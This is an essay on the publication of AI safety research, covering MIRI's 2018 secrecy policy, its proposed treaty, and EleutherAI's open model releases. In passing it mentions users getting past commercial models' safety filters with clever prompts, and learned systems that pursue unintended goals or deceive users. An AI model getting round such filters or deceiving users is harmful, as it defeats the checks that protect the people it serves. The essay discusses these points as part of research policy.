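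The H3 case is harder to dismiss now than it was in 2023, when one defender of interpretability research argued that no advance of this kind had reached the best models or survived scaling up. *Advancing Intelligent Sequence Modeling* (2025) describes how Mamba's approach replaced H3's fixed design, and by 2026 developers had built Mamba into large language models. *Massive Activations in Hybrid Linear Attention Large Language Models* (2026) gives the examples of Jamba and Nemotron-H, which both combine Mamba with attention.

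*The Evolution of Attention in Large Language Models* (Tan, Shen and colleagues, 2026) classified 58 publicly documented model releases. None of the six releases from 2022 and 2023 had a hybrid design, compared with 36% of the 25 from 2024 and 2025 and 63% of the 27 from 2026. These figures greatly overstate the influence of induction heads, because they include models that simply alternate between short-range and long-range attention and others that use recurrent layers from a separate line of research. Tan and colleagues also chose their sample by hand and drew no conclusions about which designs make models better.

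### The debate over publishing interpretability research

Concern about H3 helped prompt a wider discussion. In *Should We Publish Mechanistic Interpretability Research?*, Hobbhahn and Chan (2023) argued that alignment probably needs many people who build on each other's results, and that newcomers can't join in if those results circulate only in private. They added that publication brings feedback and makes the field more respectable to academics. But they also acknowledged that interpretability could improve models directly, inspire someone else's improvement, or help engineers fix problems faster. They knew of no direct improvements and only two papers inspired by interpretability, whose authors confirmed that induction heads were a core motivation. They concluded that whether to publish depends on the result, and that researchers should show the riskiest results to a few trusted people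 first.

In a comment on the post, James Payor said he admired Anthropic's research on transformers but thought publishing it had been quite harmful, and cited Hyena as an example of work it inspired. Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher, saw a huge potential benefit in drawing more people into the field. Payor replied that exciting results also attract capabilities researchers, of whom there are more. Another commenter thought interpretability would improve mainly through software tools that thousands of people use and correct. He preferred a world in which capabilities were six months further ahead but everyone could look inside their models.

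One contributor thought that interpretability had done little for capabilities only because it wasn't very good yet, and that researchers who understood a network well enough to align it would probably also know how to make it more powerful. On this view, interpretability's reassuring record so far is weak evidence about the effects of the results that matter most. *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* lends this some support by crediting years of study of attention with numerous fundamental improvements to models. But it counts informal analysis by any machine learning researcher as interpretability, so people working on alignment may have contributed nothing to most of these improvements.

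### How often alignment research helps capabilities

Nobody has properly measured whether alignment research has sped up AI capabilities. A critic of Tamsin Leake's proposal to stop publishing thought that alignment work had produced very few capabilities insights, and possibly none. "Very few" fits the public record, but "none" is hard to defend given RLHF and H3.

In a rough count of AI papers from 2021, Hobbhahn and Räuker found 533 on safety, compared with 35,000 to 47,000 on AI in general, so safety made up 1.1–1.5% of the total. If the average safety paper helped capabilities as much as the average AI paper, all of the year's safety research would have brought powerful AI forward by about four to six days. The true figure should be lower, since most safety researchers aren't trying to improve capabilities. Only a handful of harmful cases are known, against hundreds of safety papers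 a year, so the chance of harm is probably well below the 5% in the worked example.

A few results do most of the good and most of the harm, so averages can mislead. Someone could publish a hundred harmless papers and then one that advances capabilities as much as the original transformer paper did. The known cases also omit any unacknowledged influence.

People who favor secrecy also reply that they can't name their best examples, because pointing out an overlooked result that would speed up AI could cause the harm they fear. Leake's critic thought a few clear examples would be worth the risk, because they would persuade many other researchers to publish less. Failing that, a trusted third party could look at the examples and confirm that they exist. Secrecy may explain why people don't name dangerous results that nobody has used yet, but it can't easily explain a shortage of older examples.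 If an alignment result from 2017 had greatly sped up AI, companies would have been using it for years, and naming it now would do little harm. RLHF is an example of this, and people argue about it openly.

### Whether leading companies still need outside research

Most of these cases date from a time when companies and academics shared much more. In February 2024, Semafor's *Tech companies go dark about AI advances* reported that top AI firms were asking employees to keep their results secret and in some cases to stop publishing. In June 2026, Bratton's *Billionaire Databricks and Perplexity Co-Founder Pitches AI Researchers* described the most advanced companies as still cutting back on sharing. They also withhold some safety research, according to current and former employees cited in *On closed-door AI safety research*, which calls the evidence limited and anecdotal.

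The more private results a company holds, the less likely it is to learn anything new from an outsider's paper. But it can still read everyone else's papers, and a single missing idea may be more valuable to a company with enough computing power to use it immediately. Outsiders can't tell how often companies benefit from outside papers in this way, because the leading companies don't reveal how they build their models.

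There is better evidence that published research has helped companies that release their models. Gu and Dao published Mamba while working at two universities, and developers such as Nvidia built on it in models such as Nemotron-H. The AI researcher Sara Hooker said in The Logic that open models trail company-owned ones by more at handling images and text together than at language alone. Companies had begun to publish less before models could combine images and text. This suggests that published research helps weaker developers keep up.

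An alignment paper that happens to make training cheaper would therefore probably help these developers more than the leaders. It could still bring dangerous AI closer if the competition made the leaders move faster. Habryka had a related worry about ChatGPT, which he expected to draw more companies into the field.

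## MIRI's policy of withholding results by default

MIRI announced its secrecy policy in November 2018, four years before ChatGPT and H3, so its leaders had few examples of alignment research speeding up AI. They relied mostly on arguments about where their own research might lead and how their researchers worked best. At the time, they had the highest hopes for a research program MIRI started in 2017, and the policy kept nearly all of it private.

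### What the rule covered

The policy kept most results internal by default. Nate Soares, then MIRI's executive director, wrote that a decision to release a result would usually rest on a specific safety benefit that MIRI expected from the release. A lack of apparent danger was therefore not enough reason to publish. Soares set no date for reconsidering withheld results.

The choice of default matters most for results that nobody can classify as helpful or dangerous. Suppose a group produces 100 results, of which ten would clearly help safety, five are clearly dangerous, and 85 could turn out either way. With the same judgments about each result, the group would release 95 if it published by default but only ten if it withheld by default. Early theoretical work is usually hard to classify, so the default probably determined what happened to most of MIRI's research.

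MIRI continued to publish some work. In 2018 Scott Garrabrant and Abram Demski published "Embedded Agency", about how to describe an agent that is part of the world it reasons about, and so is smaller than that world and must reason about itself. Evan Hubinger and four coauthors followed with "Risks from Learned Optimization", which explains how training a system for one goal can produce one that pursues another (MIRI, 2019). In 2020 Garrabrant released Cartesian frames, a way of modeling agents in which the boundary between agent and environment depends on how the situation is described. Vanessa Kosoy and Alex Appel developed infra-Bayesianism, a theory of how to reason when the truth may not be among the possibilities considered. But MIRI (2020) warned readers that its public work was unrepresentative, and it also withheld most of its other research.

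### The research that MIRI withheld

Developers train neural networks by gradient descent, in which a program repeatedly makes small adjustments to the numbers inside the network to reduce its errors. Nobody chooses what the numbers mean, so it is hard to tell what goals the finished network has. MIRI's leaders thought that a powerful system built this way would be too opaque to align. They wanted "entirely new low-level foundations for optimization", meaning a different general way for machines to search for good solutions, one that people could understand from the start.

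Soares also said that MIRI was looking for parts of thinking that could be made transparent without returning to the hand-written rules of early AI, and that it was running software experiments on deeper alignment problems than anyone had tried to simulate before. The ideas came from Soares, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Benya Fallenstein, who had begun a forerunner of the work about three years earlier. Unlike MIRI's older mathematical work, the research program could use good engineers as well as a rare kind of mathematician.

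The team wrote much of its code in Haskell, a language that builds programs out of mathematical functions, and often thought about it in terms of type theory. A type specifies what kind of data a piece of code accepts, so before a program runs, a computer can catch errors such as adding a number to a name. More elaborate types can specify that a list has exactly three entries. In 2019 Soares also mentioned order theory, the mathematics of how things rank above or below each other, as the sort of tool that might fit three seemingly unrelated problems. He didn't identify the problems and offered the example only to illustrate what the work was like.

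Outsiders had to guess at what MIRI withheld. In the comments on *On MIRI's new research directions* (Bensinger, 2018), a LessWrong post linking to the announcement, Charlie Steiner doubted that any new foundation could make AI simple to understand, because a program that recognizes cats has to be complicated whatever it is built from. He thought designers might still make the complexity easier to follow by using small, reusable, understandable parts. MIRI's researchers may have had an answer to this objection, or it may have eventually stopped them.

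### Haste and half-formed ideas

Soares wanted to describe how he thought about the policy, not to prove that any reasonable person would adopt it. Much of his thinking came from the kind of progress MIRI was after, which he called "deconfusion". This means becoming able to think about a subject without accidentally talking nonsense. For example, a ten-year-old may wonder what happens when you subtract infinity from both sides of an equation. The best mathematicians of 1700 were also confused about infinity, but a student today can learn the concepts that cleared this up.

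MIRI was in a hurry to reach that kind of clarity before anyone built AGI, and Soares thought it would get there faster if researchers didn't have to justify their intuitions to a wide audience. He pointed out that early scientific work has often come from isolated people, and that startup founders find it useful to work in stealth. Ben Pace, another commenter on the LessWrong post, thought this was obviously right. He quoted the mathematician Alexander Grothendieck, who said that three years of working alone had given him the confidence to ignore what his colleagues took for granted.

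This is a good reason to spend less time on polished papers, but a weaker one for keeping the ideas secret. Donald Hobson suggested that MIRI post rough notes once it was confident they were safe, because dedicated readers would work through them anyway. If the goal was deconfusion, explaining ideas to outsiders can also be part of the research. Soares himself wrote that writing the logical induction paper had made the researchers less confused, and MIRI said that producing "Risks from Learned Optimization" had significantly clarified its thinking.

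Soares also thought outsiders would gain little from seeing MIRI's ideas early. He compared them to the notebooks of Michael Faraday, who recorded his discoveries about electricity and magnetism in hundreds of pages of notes and diagrams. James Clerk Maxwell later expressed the same intuitions in a few equations, and most scientists lost little by waiting for those. Soares had some evidence that MIRI was at the notebook stage. Machine learning researchers weren't using its theories, and people who had read its papers often badly misunderstood why it had written them.

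The analogy also works against him, because Maxwell found his equations by reading Faraday. If Faraday had kept his notes private until he could distill them himself, physics might have waited much longer. A few outsiders can be enough to make sharing worthwhile, and MIRI had some. "Risks from Learned Optimization" prompted research by other people that delighted MIRI. A student planning a dissertation on related problems said on LessWrong that it would be frustrating to duplicate insights MIRI already had, although he understood the policy and thought it might be beneficial. Hobson worried that the policy would keep future recruits from spending years learning to think along MIRI's lines before they applied. Soares conceded that losing collaborators who cared about the same problems was a real drawback.

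### The closed rooms

Soares's most unusual argument was about what researchers allow themselves to think. Many people at MIRI knew that an idea about alignment might also help someone build a more powerful system, and that checking for this took a lot of effort, so they flinched away from certain ideas. Soares said he did this himself, and he thought the ideas they avoided might include most of the deep insights MIRI was looking for.

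Before adopting the policy, MIRI had tried closed retreats and research rooms where everyone understood that no idea would get out, except perhaps after a "lengthy and irritating bureaucratic process" and with everyone's active support. Researchers reported that they could think more freely there and that their brainstorming was longer and more wide-ranging. The new policy extended these conditions to most of MIRI's work, so researchers could share an idea with colleagues right away and weigh its dangers only when someone wanted to share it more widely.

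These reports are the closest thing to an experiment behind the policy, but they are weak evidence. Soares didn't say how many people took part or how often, and he couldn't describe the resulting ideas without giving them away. The researchers also knew what the rooms were for. Retreats can also be stimulating for other reasons. MIRI wrote in 2020 that small alignment retreats seemed to lead to unusually many productive conversations, and presumed that much of their energy came from being novel and short. Comparing closed and open retreats would have helped separate these effects.

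The mechanism is plausible, and people with different views of secrecy have described it. David Manheim said that Soares's account resonated with him because people in biosecurity avoid talking publicly about how to prevent certain threats, in case this gives someone ideas. Leo Gao raised a similar worry in his reply to Tamsin Leake's call to stop publishing. MIRI tried to solve this by letting people say whatever they liked to one another.

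MIRI could have given researchers this privacy and still published most results after a private review. Researchers might have relaxed less if they expected their ideas to come out a month later, but Soares had no evidence on how long the privacy needed to last. The closed rooms are therefore much stronger evidence for a private stage of research than for keeping results private indefinitely.

### Not knowing what an insight will unlock

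Soares's comparison between interval arithmetic and probability theory also has consequences for disclosure policy. If MIRI's theory of alignment turned out like interval arithmetic, which can't speed up computing, Soares wanted to distribute it as widely as possible so that people building AI would adopt it. If the theory resembled probability theory, which helped lead to machine learning, it was much less clear that spreading it would do any good.

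Soares didn't know which kind of theory he would get. The withheld program looks closer to probability theory than most of MIRI's earlier work does, because it aimed for a method as broadly applicable as gradient descent. MIRI wasn't trying to beat machine learning on speed or efficiency, and Soares said its algorithms wouldn't be sorting cat pictures anytime soon. But someone who cared only about performance might have tried to make a new general method faster or more efficient.

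The danger also depended on how far away AGI was. If deep learning was already close to producing it, an unusual theory would have little time to influence capabilities, so secrecy would prevent little harm. People at MIRI disagreed about the timing, and Soares didn't want a policy that was safe only if AGI was near. AI has since advanced very quickly through deep learning, the case in which he expected this reason for secrecy to matter least. He couldn't have known that in 2018, and preparing for a slower path was reasonable.

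Deciding when to stop withholding a result is harder. Soares accepted "potentially very long delays" because the consequences of an insight can take years to appear. MIRI had no quick test for whether an abstract idea was dangerous, so it might know little more after a year of waiting. Soares expected MIRI to make better decisions later, but he acknowledged that delay leaves others less time to build on a result and makes it more likely that someone will waste effort rediscovering it.

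### The costs MIRI expected

Soares listed five ways in which the policy would make MIRI's work harder:

- MIRI would find it harder to attract new researchers and to judge them, since it would have fewer chances to try out collaborations.
- Researchers elsewhere would make slower progress without MIRI's insights.
- MIRI would get fewer ideas and less feedback from visitors and other outside researchers.
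- Donors would find it harder to tell whether the work deserved their money.
- Keeping secrets would take effort and put a strain on relationships.

He expected these drawbacks to be substantial. MIRI would work hard to offset the damage to recruitment, and he wasn't very worried about slowing down other researchers, because he thought they got little from its early ideas. He expected MIRI to suffer the other three drawbacks more or less in full.

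He accepted them because he thought the policy would still significantly speed up MIRI's research overall. By then, many other people were trying to persuade the field to take AI risk seriously, so MIRI thought it could contribute more by working directly on the technical problem. It also had more money, and spent just over $3.75 million in 2018, up from a budget of $2.1 million the year before. MIRI's *Our 2019 Fundraiser Review* (2020) acknowledged that some donors held back because of the policy, but MIRI still built up a research team of about 20 people.

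Soares never quantified the tradeoff, which would have been hard to do. The expected gain was research that MIRI would otherwise have done more slowly or not at all, and nobody can observe how the same team would have performed working openly.

### What came of the research

In its review of 2018, MIRI described work on the new program as "steady and significant" but said it was going significantly slower than it would like, partly because of the usual difficulties of building software. In the same review, MIRI scored its published research against predictions made the year before by Garrabrant, who led the agent foundations work. On his scale, 1 means limited progress, 2 means weak to modest and 3 means modest.

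| Area of published research | Predicted | Actual |
|---|---|---|
| Decision theory | 3 | 2 |
| How an agent can model a world that contains it | 3 | 1 |
| How an agent can delegate to a successor it can trust | 2 | 1 |
| How to keep parts of a system from working against the whole | 2 | 2 |
| Other | 2 | 2 |

Published work fell short of the prediction in three areas and exceeded it in none. MIRI had kept more of its research private than Garrabrant expected, so the scores are a weak measure of how much it achieved in total. It then stopped making these predictions because it couldn't tell what it would disclose in 2019, and so lost a simple way to check its expectations in public.

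A year later, Soares gave MIRI's donors a mixed report. He said that 2019 had gone slower than expected but that he had "a sense of steady progress". He felt less confused each week. He and his colleagues would stare at an obstacle for hours, realize they had been thinking about it wrongly, and come away with a clearer understanding. He was disappointed by how long this had taken, since he had expected more exciting results by then, but he still thought they would come reasonably soon.

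In December 2020 Soares wrote that MIRI's research project had "largely failed", in the sense that neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to keep it as their main focus. Part of the reason was that they thought alignment was very hard and AGI might not be far off, so a slow project was worth abandoning for one with a better chance. The *December 2020 Newsletter* (2020) announced that MIRI was scaling back the research and looking for other approaches.

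Soares didn't know why the project had failed. He thought MIRI might have carried it out badly, the problem might be very hard, or the underlying theory might be wrong. His weekly sense of growing clarity had been a poor guide to whether the research would succeed, because a researcher can become less confused about an approach that will never work.

Secrecy may have contributed to the program's failure. Outside programmers could perhaps have helped MIRI build its software faster, and outside mathematicians might have noticed a flaw in the theory. But if the problem was too hard, an open project would have failed as well. Soares had described the work as "blue sky" research, which often fails even when done openly. MIRI had also started the program in 2017, before it announced the policy. The failure doesn't show that secrecy was a mistake or that it sped up the research, as Soares had predicted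 it would.

Because MIRI withheld its results, other people could learn very little from its attempt to find an alternative to gradient descent. A researcher with the same goal can't check whether MIRI already tried an idea, or see where it got stuck.

### What happened to the withheld work

The program ended gradually. MIRI said that many of its people, including Soares, still had some hope for the theory. Some staff tried to rescue the project, some moved on to other experiments, and some left. MIRI continued to support the research on a smaller scale in 2021 and 2022.

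MIRI doesn't appear to have released the technical details since then. It came closer to publishing one by-product of the new program, Soares's solution to the original version of the tiling agents problem, which concerns how an agent can justify trusting a successor that reasons the way it does. Soares said in 2018 that a paper would be out soon, "or, at least, eventually", and MIRI's review of that year still called it forthcoming.

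The original reasons for secrecy still apply after researchers abandon a project. If the theory was sound and MIRI only carried it out badly, someone else might make it work and use it to build more powerful AI. Writing it up would also take time from people who have moved on to other things. But a description of the failure could save other alignment researchers from repeating it, which is the kind of specific safety benefit the 2018 rule required. Both the danger and the benefit are hard to estimate because Soares is uncertain why the project failed.

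### From private research to public argument

In 2018 Soares stressed that when MIRI said it did alignment research, "we really genuinely don't mean outreach". By 2024 MIRI had almost reversed its priorities. Its *April 2024 Newsletter* (2024) summarized the new strategy from its *2024 Mission and Strategy Update*, which put public communication and policy change first. MIRI's leaders had become more pessimistic about anyone solving alignment in time, and somewhat more hopeful that governments would agree to halt the most advanced AI development for long enough to find another way forward.

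In a follow-up that May, MIRI (2024) said its communications aimed to convince the major powers to shut down frontier AI development worldwide. It continued some alignment research, "though much less than before", a member of its communications team wrote on the Effective Altruism Forum. The 2018 rule matters less to MIRI now because MIRI does less of the work the rule covered.

Secrecy also fits this strategy badly. In 2018, Pace defended the policy on the grounds that MIRI was concentrating entirely on research, but called it a very bad strategy for outreach or for building a field. An organization that wants voters and officials to accept drastic measures has to explain itself in public. Soares and Yudkowsky did so in their bestselling book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which was the focus of MIRI's efforts in 2025 (MIRI, 2025). On the book's first anniversary, Yudkowsky, Soares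 and Sabien (2026) announced a giveaway of 1,000 electronic copies.

### Restricting publication by treaty

MIRI still thinks some AI research is too dangerous to publish. Its 2018 policy covered only its own research, but it now wants governments to restrict everyone's. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, published on the book's website, would have an international agency sort restricted research into two classes, controlled and banned. Governments would monitor research in the controlled class and make it available to the agency for review. They would prohibit research in the banned class, and nobody could share it by any means, including teaching and publishing.

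The draft restricts any improvement in training methods that would make advanced models more capable or efficient. Each country would also set up a secure way for researchers to report restricted discoveries they make by accident. If a safety researcher stumbled on a way to train models with half the computing power, she would report it there instead of having to decide alone whether to publish it.

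MIRI's Technical Governance Team revised the proposal in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), which it offered as an illustration for governments to negotiate over. The revised version would begin with the United States and China. According to MIRI's *Summary* (2026), it covers new ways of training general-purpose AI if they would "significantly increase" capabilities toward superintelligence or "dramatically reduce" the computing power required. The book's draft was broader and covered any improvement. Narrow uses of AI, such as medical diagnosis, and research without dangerous properties would remain legal.

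MIRI cites as a precedent the "born secret" doctrine of the US Atomic Energy Act of 1946, under which certain information about nuclear weapons is secret from the moment someone produces it. The doctrine's legal standing is uncertain. In 1979 the US government went to court to stop *The Progressive* from publishing what the magazine called the secret of the hydrogen bomb. The government then dropped the case as moot, so the Supreme Court never ruled on whether the doctrine violates the right to free speech.

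A treaty would fix a weakness of the 2018 policy, which couldn't stop anyone outside MIRI from publishing the same discovery. But the officials applying it would face the problem Soares described in 2018. They would have to predict what an insight might lead to, probably while knowing less about it than the people who had it. Cautious officials could block alignment research that resembled capabilities research.

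The book's draft might have stopped MIRI's own withheld program. It restricts research into kinds of AI "beyond machine learning", and MIRI spent several years looking for an alternative to the main method of machine learning. Soares and Yudkowsky might accept that loss, because by the time of the 2024 strategy they thought people at their present level of intelligence shouldn't attempt technical alignment at all, and should first find ways to make humans smarter.

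The agreement would also keep some safety evidence secret. Its technical body could test new AI models and share summaries of the results, but the details would stay confidential unless its director-general decided that releasing them was necessary to reduce the chance of human extinction. This is close to MIRI's 2018 rule, but the condition for release is stricter and an international official would make the decision.

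## EleutherAI's case for publishing models, data and code

In June 2019, seven months after MIRI announced its secrecy policy, one of its researchers helped persuade Connor Leahy, a student in Munich, not to publish a language model. A year later Leahy helped start EleutherAI, which published some of the largest open language models of its time.

### A copy of GPT-2

Leahy, an undergraduate who had taught himself machine learning, built a copy of GPT-2, whose full version OpenAI was still withholding. OpenAI knew some researchers could rebuild the model but expected few to do so at first. In *Replicating GPT2–1.5B* (Leahy, 2019), he estimated that the project took him about 200 hours and €600–800. Google lent him the chips for free, and he trained the model for about a week. On June 6 he announced that he would release it on July 1 unless someone gave him a convincing reason not to.

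A week later Leahy decided against it. *The Hacker Learns to Trust*, a LessWrong post that quotes his explanations at length, describes how he changed his mind. He first talked for an hour with three people from OpenAI, who were friendly and told him more about the possible dangers, but they didn't convince him. Then he talked to Buck Shlegeris of MIRI. Leahy came away thinking that somebody will someday build a truly dangerous system, and that by then researchers need to be used to delaying a release over safety concerns without facing ridicule or damage to their careers. He thought this mattered more than GPT-2 itself, and he still stood by most of his earlier arguments about the model.

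One reader thought Leahy should have written to OpenAI privately before announcing anything. But talking to OpenAI didn't change Leahy's mind, and Shlegeris confirmed that he would not have talked to Leahy without the public announcement.

The copy also turned out to be bad. In his *Addendum* (2019), Leahy admitted that he had let his training and test data mix and had never properly checked how strong the model was. On a test of predicting the last word of a passage, where lower scores are better, GPT-2 scored 8.6 and his copy scored 109.5. He doubted that it was as dangerous as even the smallest version OpenAI had released, though he thought someone might save computing power by using it as a starting point. A critic on LessWrong called his restraint purely symbolic. That is mostly right, but Leahy was trying to set a precedent, and he gave up little by setting it with a harmless model.

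According to OpenAI's *GPT-2 6-month follow-up*, Hugging Face also decided not to release the large GPT-2 model. But Gokaslan, Cohen and colleagues announced in *OpenGPT-2* that they had trained their own copy at Brown University and were publishing the weights. As the unilateralist's curse predicts, one group's decision was enough to make a copy public even though OpenAI and Hugging Face had held back. Vanya Cohen argued in MIT Technology Review that withholding GPT-2 did more to slow research on countermeasures than to slow copying. Willison (2024) noted in *GPT-2 five years later* that by June 2024 a model of that class cost about $20 to train from scratch.

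### What EleutherAI released

OpenAI described GPT-3 in a paper in 2020 but kept the weights private and sold access to the model. Leahy told VentureBeat (*Meet the people trying to replicate and open-source OpenAI's GPT-3*) that EleutherAI began as "something of a joke" when he suggested on a Discord server that someone should copy GPT-3. He still had access to Google's chips from the GPT-2 project. EleutherAI (2021) recalled that the founders didn't expect to get far. In January 2021, the cloud company CoreWeave agreed to supply more hardware. In return, EleutherAI would thank it prominently, try to make the model cheaper to run, and publish the weights.

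| Release | Date | What it was |
|---|---|---|
| The Pile | Around New Year 2021 | 800 gigabytes of varied text for training language models |
| GPT-Neo | March 2021 | Models with 1.3 and 2.7 billion parameters |
| GPT-J | June 2021 | A 6-billion-parameter model about as good as the GPT-3 version of similar size |
| GPT-NeoX-20B | February 2022 | A 20-billion-parameter model, then the largest freely available |
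| Pythia | December 2022 | A family of models from 19 million to 13 billion parameters |

EleutherAI did not always foresee the effects of a release. The GPT-Neo models sat on its hard drives for months because the team considered them practice runs and didn't think anyone would care. After the release, people downloaded the models more than 100,000 times.

Leahy had argued for caution in 2019 but later helped copy GPT-3. In the 2021 post *Why Release A Large Language Model?*, EleutherAI called AI safety one of the most important problems to work on, if not the most important, but said it was "quite certain" that releasing a model like GPT-3 would do more good than harm. It argued that safety researchers needed large models to study, that publishing the GPT-3 paper had already done most of the damage, and that keeping models secret would not protect society from misuse.

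### Access for safety researchers

EleutherAI took seriously the possibility that the first AI powerful enough to transform society would be a much larger version of existing language models. In that case, studying current models would be direct preparation for it. Interpretability researchers need the weights, because they can't look inside a model by sending it prompts. Small models weren't enough, since some abilities, such as learning a task from a few examples in the prompt, became noticeable only in large ones. GPT-3 had existed for about a year without causing a catastrophe, so EleutherAI was confident that a model of that size would be safe enough to study.

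Researchers used the models. In 2022 Leahy pointed to work from David Bau's laboratory that used GPT-J to study a model's knowledge, and to Redwood Research's use of GPT-Neo. EleutherAI also offered partly trained copies of GPT-NeoX-20B to anyone who asked, but about a year later it reported that it had received no serious requests.

Pythia attracted interest much faster. Within a week of its release, two papers had cited it and a dozen people had written to say they were excited. EleutherAI had designed it to answer specific questions about how models change during training and how those changes depend on size.

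When a model reproduces a paragraph from a news article, outsiders can't tell whether it was trained on the article, or how often, if the company that owns it keeps the training data secret. With EleutherAI's Pythia models, a researcher can search the training data for the paragraph and find when it came up in training. She can then compare the checkpoints saved just before and after that point to see whether the model learned to reproduce it then. She can repeat the test on a larger Pythia model trained on the same text in the same order, so any difference is probably due to size. EleutherAI's researchers used Pythia to study why models memorize text, and began similar work on how models acquire social biases. A researcher who wanted to know when a model starts deceiving users would need the same materials.

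The case for access was strongest in the first two years. By the end of 2022, GPT-NeoX-20B had fallen from the largest freely available language model to a three-way tie for sixth. EleutherAI concluded that researchers no longer depended on the group for large models, and it turned to studying them. Another large model from EleutherAI would by then have added much less than GPT-J did, but open data and checkpoints were still rare.

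Stella Biderman, EleutherAI's executive director, told a US Senate forum in *EleutherAI on AI, Innovation, and the Open Source Ecosystem* that even companies that published their finished models increasingly kept the details of training secret. She said this made it impossible to answer basic questions, such as whether a model had derived an answer or repeated it from its training data.

### What the GPT-3 paper gave away

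EleutherAI estimated that more than 99% of the damage from GPT-3 was done the moment OpenAI published the paper. The paper showed that a simple design became much more capable when developers made it bigger, so anyone with enough money could do the same. OpenAI expected a lead of about six months at best. EleutherAI listed several large models that other organizations had built, including some in China and South Korea, and added that if volunteers with donated computers could build one, almost anyone could.

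The volunteers never built a model as large as GPT-3. VentureBeat reported early in 2021 that they hoped to have a similar model as soon as August. A chip shortage delayed them, and the model they finished in January 2022 had 20 billion parameters, about a ninth of GPT-3's 175 billion. A freely available model as large as GPT-3 appeared only in 2022, about two years after the GPT-3 paper. Leahy's copy of GPT-2 is further evidence that a published design isn't enough to reproduce a model. He followed OpenAI's paper as closely as he could and used at least as much hardware, but small differences in his training setup still ruined the result.

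The argument is therefore much stronger for rich companies and governments than for everyone else. For a group that can't afford to train a large model, the weights are the scarce resource, as Shevlane and Dafoe's analysis predicts. EleutherAI's answer was that the most dangerous 1% of actors would do more than 99% of the damage, and that trying to keep the technology from them was futile. This assumes that the most dangerous actors are also well funded. That may be true of state propaganda, but a small group planning a biological attack could be very dangerous with little money.

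The 99% figure is also a guess about harm to society in general. It is fairly persuasive to alignment researchers worried about a race to build more powerful AI, because the companies in that race could train their own models and had little use for a weaker copy of GPT-3.

### Whether secrecy protects against misuse

In 2021 people worried mainly that language models would flood the internet with propaganda and spam. EleutherAI called the models a "Photoshop for text" and pointed out that society had dealt with Photoshop without banning it. EleutherAI thought people would have to study the attacks and develop defenses. It saw selling access through a company's servers as security theater, because troll farms were already cheap and recommendation algorithms already spread disinformation.

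The falling cost of GPT-2 supports part of this argument, because it meant secrecy could have protected people from a model of that class for only a few years. But defenses have developed more slowly than hoped. Cohen had hoped that open models would help people identify fake text, but Biderman told the Senate forum that nobody knew how to detect AI-generated text or images reliably, and that many products marketed as detectors were ineffective at best.

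Biderman also said that the safety filters on popular commercial models did more to make them look safe than to make them safe. Users can get around the filters with clever prompts, but a company can fix a filter when someone finds a way past it, watch for suspicious use and close accounts. A developer can't do any of this for a model running on a stranger's computer.

Fake text also differs from the dangers that now cause the most concern, so the comparison with Photoshop doesn't apply to them. Society can tolerate a lot of spam while it works out a defense, but even a few successful uses of a model that helps people make biological weapons would do too much harm.

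### What EleutherAI would not publish

EleutherAI never promised to publish everything. In the 2021 post, it said it would not release an unprecedented model, with perhaps a quadrillion parameters, because nobody could know what such a system might do. A quadrillion is about 5,700 times the size of GPT-3 and 50,000 times the size of anything EleutherAI released, so this limit had no practical effect. Leahy later described a stricter limit, under which EleutherAI would not release a model better than the best existing ones or larger than any before it. All of its releases met that condition because companies had larger private models.

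EleutherAI could hold back models much more easily than ideas, because models take months to train and a few people control the files, whereas anyone could join the group's Discord server. Phang, Bradley and colleagues (2022) explained in *EleutherAI* that almost all discussion took place in public channels. The group thought carefully before releasing a major model or dataset, but it could not check every conversation in the same way and relied on members to share information responsibly.

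Leahy said in 2022 that infohazards had been tricky to handle at EleutherAI. By his account, the group discovered at least two ways to improve AI capabilities before anyone else and kept both quiet. One was chain-of-thought prompting, in which a model writes out its reasoning step by step before it answers. EleutherAI later published it, and it became a standard way to get better answers from language models. Leahy did not name the other. He thought the group had done astoundingly well at not promoting every exciting result, but he saw obvious limits to what such an open community could keep secret. He later chose much tighter rules at Conjecture.

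If his account is right, a group known for openness discovered something valuable to every AI company and kept it secret for a while. Outsiders have only his word that EleutherAI was first. EleutherAI worked with large models every day, which probably made it much more likely to come across capabilities ideas than an alignment group doing abstract mathematics.

Phang and colleagues thought the benefits of working in public outweighed the drawbacks. Strangers offered advice, and some people with no research background became core contributors within weeks. Other groups could take ideas from EleutherAI's public channels without giving credit, but the group accepted that risk. Phang and colleagues also reported that the informal atmosphere made researchers more comfortable sharing half-supported guesses and failed experiments. MIRI had reported the same benefit from secrecy. Neither group measured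 the effect, but both reports could be true, since MIRI's researchers were afraid of giving away something dangerous, while EleutherAI's were probably more worried about looking foolish.

### Objections to releasing models

Developers can't recall a model after people have downloaded it. They also can't predict everything that people will do with it, as EleutherAI's history shows. In July 2021 OpenAI released some image generators that it had judged safe because they could draw only a fixed list of things. Six days later a programmer in EleutherAI's community combined them with another published model, CLIP, which scores how well a picture matches a description. The combination could draw whatever a user described, which made OpenAI's safety assessment out of date, though nothing terrible came of it.

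Critics also object that open releases help people build more capable AI. By 2022, many groups that trained language models were using the Pile. EleutherAI also published its training software, and CarperAI, a lab that started inside EleutherAI, released tools so that anyone could train models with RLHF. Several of EleutherAI's early members later worked for AI companies, including OpenAI.

EleutherAI doesn't really dispute that open research speeds up AI progress. Biderman told the Senate forum that open research had always been the main source of innovation in AI, including better designs and more efficient training, and she asked for more public money to keep the United States ahead. Her claim about innovation is her best argument for funding, but it also gives people who fear that AI is advancing too quickly a good reason to worry.

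An interviewer who spoke to Leahy in 2022 estimated EleutherAI's benefits and harms, using the harm from publishing the GPT-3 paper as his unit. He put GPT-J's effect between −0.4 and +0.2 and the Pile's between −0.4 and −0.1. His total ranged from −1 to about +3.3, and almost all of the benefit came from drawing people to alignment. Machine learning researchers had become interested in it through the Discord server, and four of the five core members had moved into alignment work. The numbers are guesses, and he knew that adding up the ends of ranges is not a sound way to combine them. Still, they suggest that someone sympathetic to EleutherAI could doubt the value of the releases themselves. But the releases attracted people to the server, so they probably deserve some of the credit for the community's benefits.

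### Filtering dangerous knowledge before release

By 2025 the leading companies were warning that their models might soon help novices make biological weapons. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) noted in *Deep Ignorance* that open models trailed the best private ones by only six to twelve months. EleutherAI had defended its early releases partly by arguing that models of GPT-3's size weren't very dangerous, and that defense was weakening.

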